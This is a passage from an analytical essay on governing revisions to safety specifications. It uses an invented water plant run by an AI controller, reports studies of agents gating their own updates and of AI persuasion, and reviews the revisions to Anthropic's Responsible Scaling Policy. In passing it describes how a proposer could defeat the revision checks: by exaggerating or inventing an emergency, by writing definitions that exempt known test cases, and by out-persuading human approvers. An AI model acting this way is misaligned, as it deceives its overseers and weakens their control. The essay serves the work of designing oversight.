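Proposal 4 translates "alarm" as "alarm". Suppose sensor 7 trips alone and the pump keeps going. This run contains an alarm in the old vocabulary and violates the shutdown requirement, but it contains no alarm in the new vocabulary, so the translated requirement holds. The condition fails, so the gate rejects the proposal. The correct translation of the old "alarm" is "at least one sensor has tripped", which keeps the old requirement in force. Operators could still propose to replace that requirement, but that would be an open revision.

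This works only if the proposer doesn't control how runs are read back. In institution theory, the translation determines how they are read back. If proposal 4 also read all new alarms, and only those, back as old alarms, the condition would hold automatically. Reading back must therefore start from records both versions share, such as sensor readings.

The condition can also reveal that a new model has merged cases the old one kept separate. For example, a model that tracks only the average concentration has no translation for "at most 4.0 mg/L at every sensor", and checking the condition exposes this before anyone adopts the model.

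A related test in logic is whether the new theory is a conservative extension of the old one. The new theory may add terms and axioms, but it may not prove any statement in the old vocabulary that the old theory couldn't prove. Adding a definition of "double alarm" passes. Proposal 4 fails because the new theory proves that one tripped sensor is not an alarm, while the old theory proves that it is. The test is too strict for the world model's equations, since any discovery stated in the old terms would fail it.

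### Keeping cases whose verdicts may not change

Another approach is to store a set of concrete runs with agreed verdicts and require every later version to give the same verdicts. For the water plant, one case could be a recording in which sensor 7 trips alone and the pump runs for an hour, with the verdict "violation". Proposal 4 would make that run acceptable, so the gate rejects the proposal. Every version is checked against the same cases, so the verdicts on them can't drift, however many revisions there are.

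The test cases should be raw signals, recorded before the firmware processes them. Unlike the other defences, each test then covers the parser, the world model and the formula together.

It protects only the cases in the set, so the choice of cases matters. If only one sensor trips in one run in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including such a run. Twelve runs chosen by hand, one for each sensor, would be enough to stop proposal 4 and any attempt to ignore a single sensor. A proposer who knows the cases could write a definition that treats them as exceptions, so the people in charge should keep some of them secret.

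The table shows how each defence handles proposal 4 and the two other changes of meaning described above, assuming the revision rules forbid loosening.

| Defence | Proposal 4 | Model that tracks only the average concentration | Firmware that waits 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions under the revision rules | Refused | Refused if the comparison uses all twelve readings | Missed |
| Frozen vocabulary | Refused unless it changes the text | Refused if "concentration" has a frozen definition | Missed |
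| Translation that preserves truth | Refused | Refused | Missed |
| Fixed cases, stored as raw signals | Refused if a case has a single tripped sensor | Refused if a case has a local excess | Refused if a case depends on the delay |

Fixed cases need maintenance too. New sensors may produce signals that can't be compared with the old recordings, in which case people must record new cases and decide the verdicts again. Some original verdicts may also have been wrong. If single-sensor trips nearly always turn out to be false alarms, the operators may have good reason to change the verdicts on those twelve cases, but they would have to do so openly, case by case.

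## When loosening a specification is the safer choice

Most of the revision rules so far are meant to prevent loosening. But designers write the first version of a specification before the system has run, so some of its limits will be wrong, and others will become wrong as conditions change. Rules against loosening can prevent these limits from being corrected. Searching the version graph for dead ends can reveal blocked repairs in advance, but only those the designers thought to list.

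### A chlorine limit that allows an outbreak

How well chlorine kills germs depends on exposure, which is the concentration multiplied by the contact time. Suppose the water in the invented plant normally spends 33 minutes in contact with chlorine. At the baseline's limit of 4.0 mg/L, the exposure is 132 mg·min/L.

Then a new housing estate raises demand. Water moves through the plant faster, so contact time falls to 30 minutes and exposure falls to 120. The plant's laboratory also finds a bacterium in the river that nobody had looked for when they wrote the baseline, and tests show that it survives any exposure below 132. Raising the limit to 4.4 mg/L would bring the exposure back to 132. Doctors expect a few months at that concentration to cause mild irritation at worst, while an outbreak could put hundreds of people in hospital.

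| Rule | Response to a limit of 4.4 mg/L | Highest exposure at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of at most 2.5% per revision | Refused in one step, permitted in four | 132 or more |
| Tightening only | Refused | 120 |
| Total rise of at most 5% | Refused above 4.2 | 126 |
| Envelope capped at 4.1 | Refused above 4.1 | 123 |
| No raise within two revisions of another | Permitted at once | 132 or more |
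| At most two raises of 0.1 mg/L | Refused above 4.2 | 126 |
| Above 4.0 for at most two versions in a row | Permitted at once, then reversed at the third version | 132 or more |

Only three rules in the table permit the repair, and none of them caps the limit. The rules that do cap it use no evidence about the river, so a guarantee that the limit will never exceed 4.2 mg/L holds even when 4.4 would save lives. Statistical gates do use evidence, but collecting enough for Lanotte's test could take years.

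A specification that is too rigid may also end up constraining nothing, because operators facing an outbreak would probably switch off the AI controller and dose by hand.

Defenders of a fixed ceiling can reply that loosening is rarely the only remedy. The operators could ration water until contact time returned to 33 minutes, or tell people to boil it. Defenders can also point out that a specification can drift a long way through small changes that each come with a reason, and that a persuasive proposer could exaggerate or invent an outbreak. Whether to allow loosening therefore depends largely on how often such emergencies are real and how well anyone can check.

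### Making loosening harder but not impossible

A compromise is to permit loosening but demand more for it than for tightening. How much more depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *H* be the harm from accepting a loosening that nobody needed and *C* the harm from refusing one that was necessary. If *p* is the probability that it is necessary, accepting it does less expected harm when

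*p* > *H* / (*H* + *C*)

If a wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, approvers should be at least 95% sure before accepting a revision. That threshold might suit the two-sensor alarm, where refusing means some extra false alarms and accepting could mean poisoned water. In the outbreak, a wrong refusal might be ten times as bad as a wrong acceptance, which lowers the threshold to about 9%.

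Loosening a requirement should therefore need more scrutiny than tightening it when doing nothing would do little harm. When doing nothing is dangerous, tightening may need just as much scrutiny, since lowering the chlorine limit during the outbreak would be riskier than raising it. For each requirement, the designers need to decide how much scrutiny each kind of revision needs before anyone proposes one, because anyone who wants to loosen a requirement can claim there is an emergency.

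Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes something similar for agents that suggest changes to their own prompts, memory and tools. The organisation sorts possible changes into risk tiers in advance. Rewording a prompt is low risk, while changing access to sensitive data or safety-relevant control logic is high risk. A higher tier can require stricter margins, human approval or a longer trial on a small share of the work.

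At the water plant, approving the higher limit could require laboratory tests on fresh samples that the proposer did not choose. The public health authority could make the decision instead of the plant's operators, who would benefit from fewer complaints and shutdowns. The new limit could also expire after 90 days unless someone justified it again.

Expiry works only if renewal is as demanding as the first approval. If the operators renew the higher limit until everyone regards it as normal, it has become the baseline. Lonkar's framework treats any replacement of the baseline as a change that needs its own test. The new reference version may be worse than the old one by at most a stated tolerance ρ. If ε is the tolerance for ordinary updates, then after *K* replacements the system can be worse than the original by at most

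ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

With ε = 0.02 and five replacements at 0.01 each, the bound is 0.07. It grows with every replacement, so it limits drift only if somebody also caps the sum. It also assumes that the measure of quality and the mix of cases stay the same.

Reversing a revision does not undo its effects. Restoring the old limit would not help anyone the higher dose had already harmed. Lonkar gives a similar warning about agents that take irreversible actions outside their own system.

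### What cautious gates cost

Lonkar also simulated how many good updates a cautious gate loses. Each campaign contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good (a true gain of 0.25 on a main measure) or harmful (a loss of 0.10). To pass, an update had to show a gain of at least 0.05 on the main measure and a loss of no more than 0.20 on a second, protected measure, whose true value never changed. The evaluator scoring the main measure was either accurate or overrated every update by a fixed amount.

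Both gates subtracted a margin for sampling error. The cautious gate also subtracted an upper bound on how much the evaluator overrated an update, estimated from a separate sample. Each row of the table covers 3,000 campaigns per setting.

| Cases per sample | Evaluator overrates by | Good updates accepted, cautious gate | Good updates accepted, simple gate | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, cautious | Campaigns with a harmful acceptance, simple |
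|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 52.6% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 76.2% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 65.7% | 100% | 0 | 2,997 |
| 20,000 | 0 or 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2,997 |

When the evaluator was accurate, the extra caution prevented no harm and blocked nearly half of the good updates. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a harmful update looked like a gain of 0.15, and the simple gate accepted at least one harmful update in almost every campaign.

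The loss at 5,000 cases comes from the size of the margins. By Lonkar's formulas, the cautious gate subtracts about 0.13 from the first update's score and about 0.18 from the tenth's, because later tests get smaller shares of the error budget. The tenth update needs a measured gain of about 0.23 to pass, and its true gain is 0.25, so it often fails by chance. The same deduction applies to the protected measure, which has only 0.20 to spare.

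With 20,000 cases per sample, the gate lost nothing, but it needed two samples for each of two measures, or 80,000 cases per update. A real gain would often be smaller than 0.25, and halving the distance between the gain and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The simulation involved no real agent.

Tests with language-model agents gave a more favourable result. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, studied agents that draft a lesson after each task and may store it in memory. Their gate tries each lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks:

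- 8 similar tasks, where the average score must rise by at least 3 points;
- 16 tasks designed to show whether the lesson applies too broadly, where it may fail on at most 5%;
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves, where the average loss may be at most 1 point.

If a lesson helps but its failures fall within one identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again.

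In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had cleared the threshold for improvement. These had failed 22.8% of the tasks in the second group, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. Removing that group of tasks made the gate more permissive. The share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%.

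Caution therefore improved performance in these tests. A likely reason is that a bad stored lesson keeps harming later tasks, whereas Lonkar's simulated updates do not affect one another. The tasks could also be checked automatically with little effort. But 16 tasks give weak assurance, since a lesson that passes all of them could still fail up to 17% of the time, at 95% confidence. Neither study revised a safety specification, so the results show only how the loss from caution can vary with the evidence available.

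It would also make sense to try narrowing a proposed change to a specification before rejecting it. At the water plant, the limit could be 4.4 mg/L only while contact time is below 33 minutes, and 4.0 mg/L otherwise. When Tang and colleagues removed the narrowing step, their agents scored 2.7 points lower on WebArena, a slightly larger drop than when they removed the second group of tasks.

### Persuading the approver

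Separate approval adds protection only if the approver can resist a persuasive argument for a bad revision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

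The advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that support this. In one large set of experiments, the density of facts in the replies mattered more than personalisation or model size, though studies disagree about how much personalisation helps.

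The experiments did not involve people who approve specifications. Unlike a participant in a text conversation, an engineer reviewing a chlorine limit has professional duties, time to check claims, and perhaps a solver's counterexample. A persuasive AI system is also not necessarily misleading, since a good proposal should change people's minds with accurate facts.

Still, a proposer with a long technical justification has the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, which expertise in arguing did not remove. Their results suggest some simple precautions. The approver could read one written case of limited length instead of having a live conversation, and the solver, rather than the proposer, could choose the example of newly permitted behaviour. Nobody has tested whether these precautions protect approvers of specifications. They would be easier to apply if requests were rare,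 as in Progent's tests, where 6% of updates were expansions.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has repeatedly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It is written in ordinary prose, so no verifier can prove that a system meets it and no solver can compare two versions. But Anthropic has published each version, usually with its reasons for the changes.

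Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second major version, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge with narrower ones.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version. The table sorts the main changes by direction, which the company does not do itself.

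| Version | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three; a model that can replicate itself autonomously triggers more evaluation, not automatically stricter safeguards | New threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
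| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional pledge to hold back without adequate safeguards | Regular public Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the Board, can request external reviews and approves the reviewers |
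| 3.4, July 2026 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | The company must disclose each redaction in public reports |

Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly revised the definitions of capability thresholds, and it is hard to tell from the changelog which way they moved.

Some of the loosenings are plausible repairs. Anthropic argued that a three-month cycle made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing. However, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that its last evaluations under the old rule finished three days late, and that it changed the interval partly in response. Lanotte's hospital example is ambiguous in the same way, since a missed deadline may mean that the deadline is wrong or that performance has slipped.

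Anthropic justified version 3.0 by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Keeping a promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

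Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only in certain circumstances. One is that it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk themselves, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own containment at least matches theirs. According to the policy, the company will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. In the terms used for contracts, the revision weakened a guarantee by adding assumptions.

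*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update and says the old version included a commitment to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any such promise from an AI company as worthless. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure, which thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong. A later thezvi post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the lost commitments among his criticisms of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing costly decisions it had made for safety, including delaying a model.

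The two sides disagree mainly about what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals would simply overtake it, Anthropic's argument is persuasive. If the pledge was putting pressure on rivals to make similar ones, dropping it removed that pressure. Rules about revisions can't settle this question, but the choice of rule would have affected which changes got attention.

### Which rules would have flagged the changes

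A rule that allowed only tightening would have blocked five of the six versions in the table. It would have prevented the removal of the pledge, but also kept the three-month cycle that Anthropic considered harmful to its testing. Splitting each version into its loosenings and tightenings would have let the new safeguards take effect while the loosenings waited for approval.

A protected core containing the pledge would have allowed versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and blocked 3.0, which seems close to what critics wanted. But version 2.2 narrowed the security standard that helps determine whether safeguards are adequate, without changing the pledge's wording. As with the redefined alarm, catching that change requires applying the revision rules to the definitions as well. Anthropic's reason was that the threats at that level mostly involve large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards,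 not employees stealing the model. An approver could accept that reason, but someone would first have to notice the change.

Version 3.4 also changed the definition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up AI research but other factors slow it, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. This change would pass a check of only the safeguards attached to the threshold.

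In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions offered marked-up comparisons of neighbouring versions for the smaller changes (2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), but not for the rewrite in 3.0. A comparison with version 1.0 would have shown the cumulative effect of the changes.

A higher burden of proof for loosening would have mattered most for version 3.0, because Anthropic was responding to a forecast. A narrower revision could have kept the pledge until a less careful rival actually moved ahead, or given the exemption an expiry date. Anthropic might answer that it needed to plan for that in advance.

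The current policy contains a few asymmetric rules. Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken a roadmap goal merely because the company cannot achieve it. If an argument that other companies' models pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the Board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But changes to the policy itself follow the same procedure whether they loosen or tighten it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust.

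Since then, the company has in some respects acted more cautiously than its policy requires. In November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing down and hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic resembles the water plant controller that stays at 3.8 mg/L while its permitted limit rises. Its conduct may be safer than the policy requires, but the policy would not stop it from becoming less cautious.
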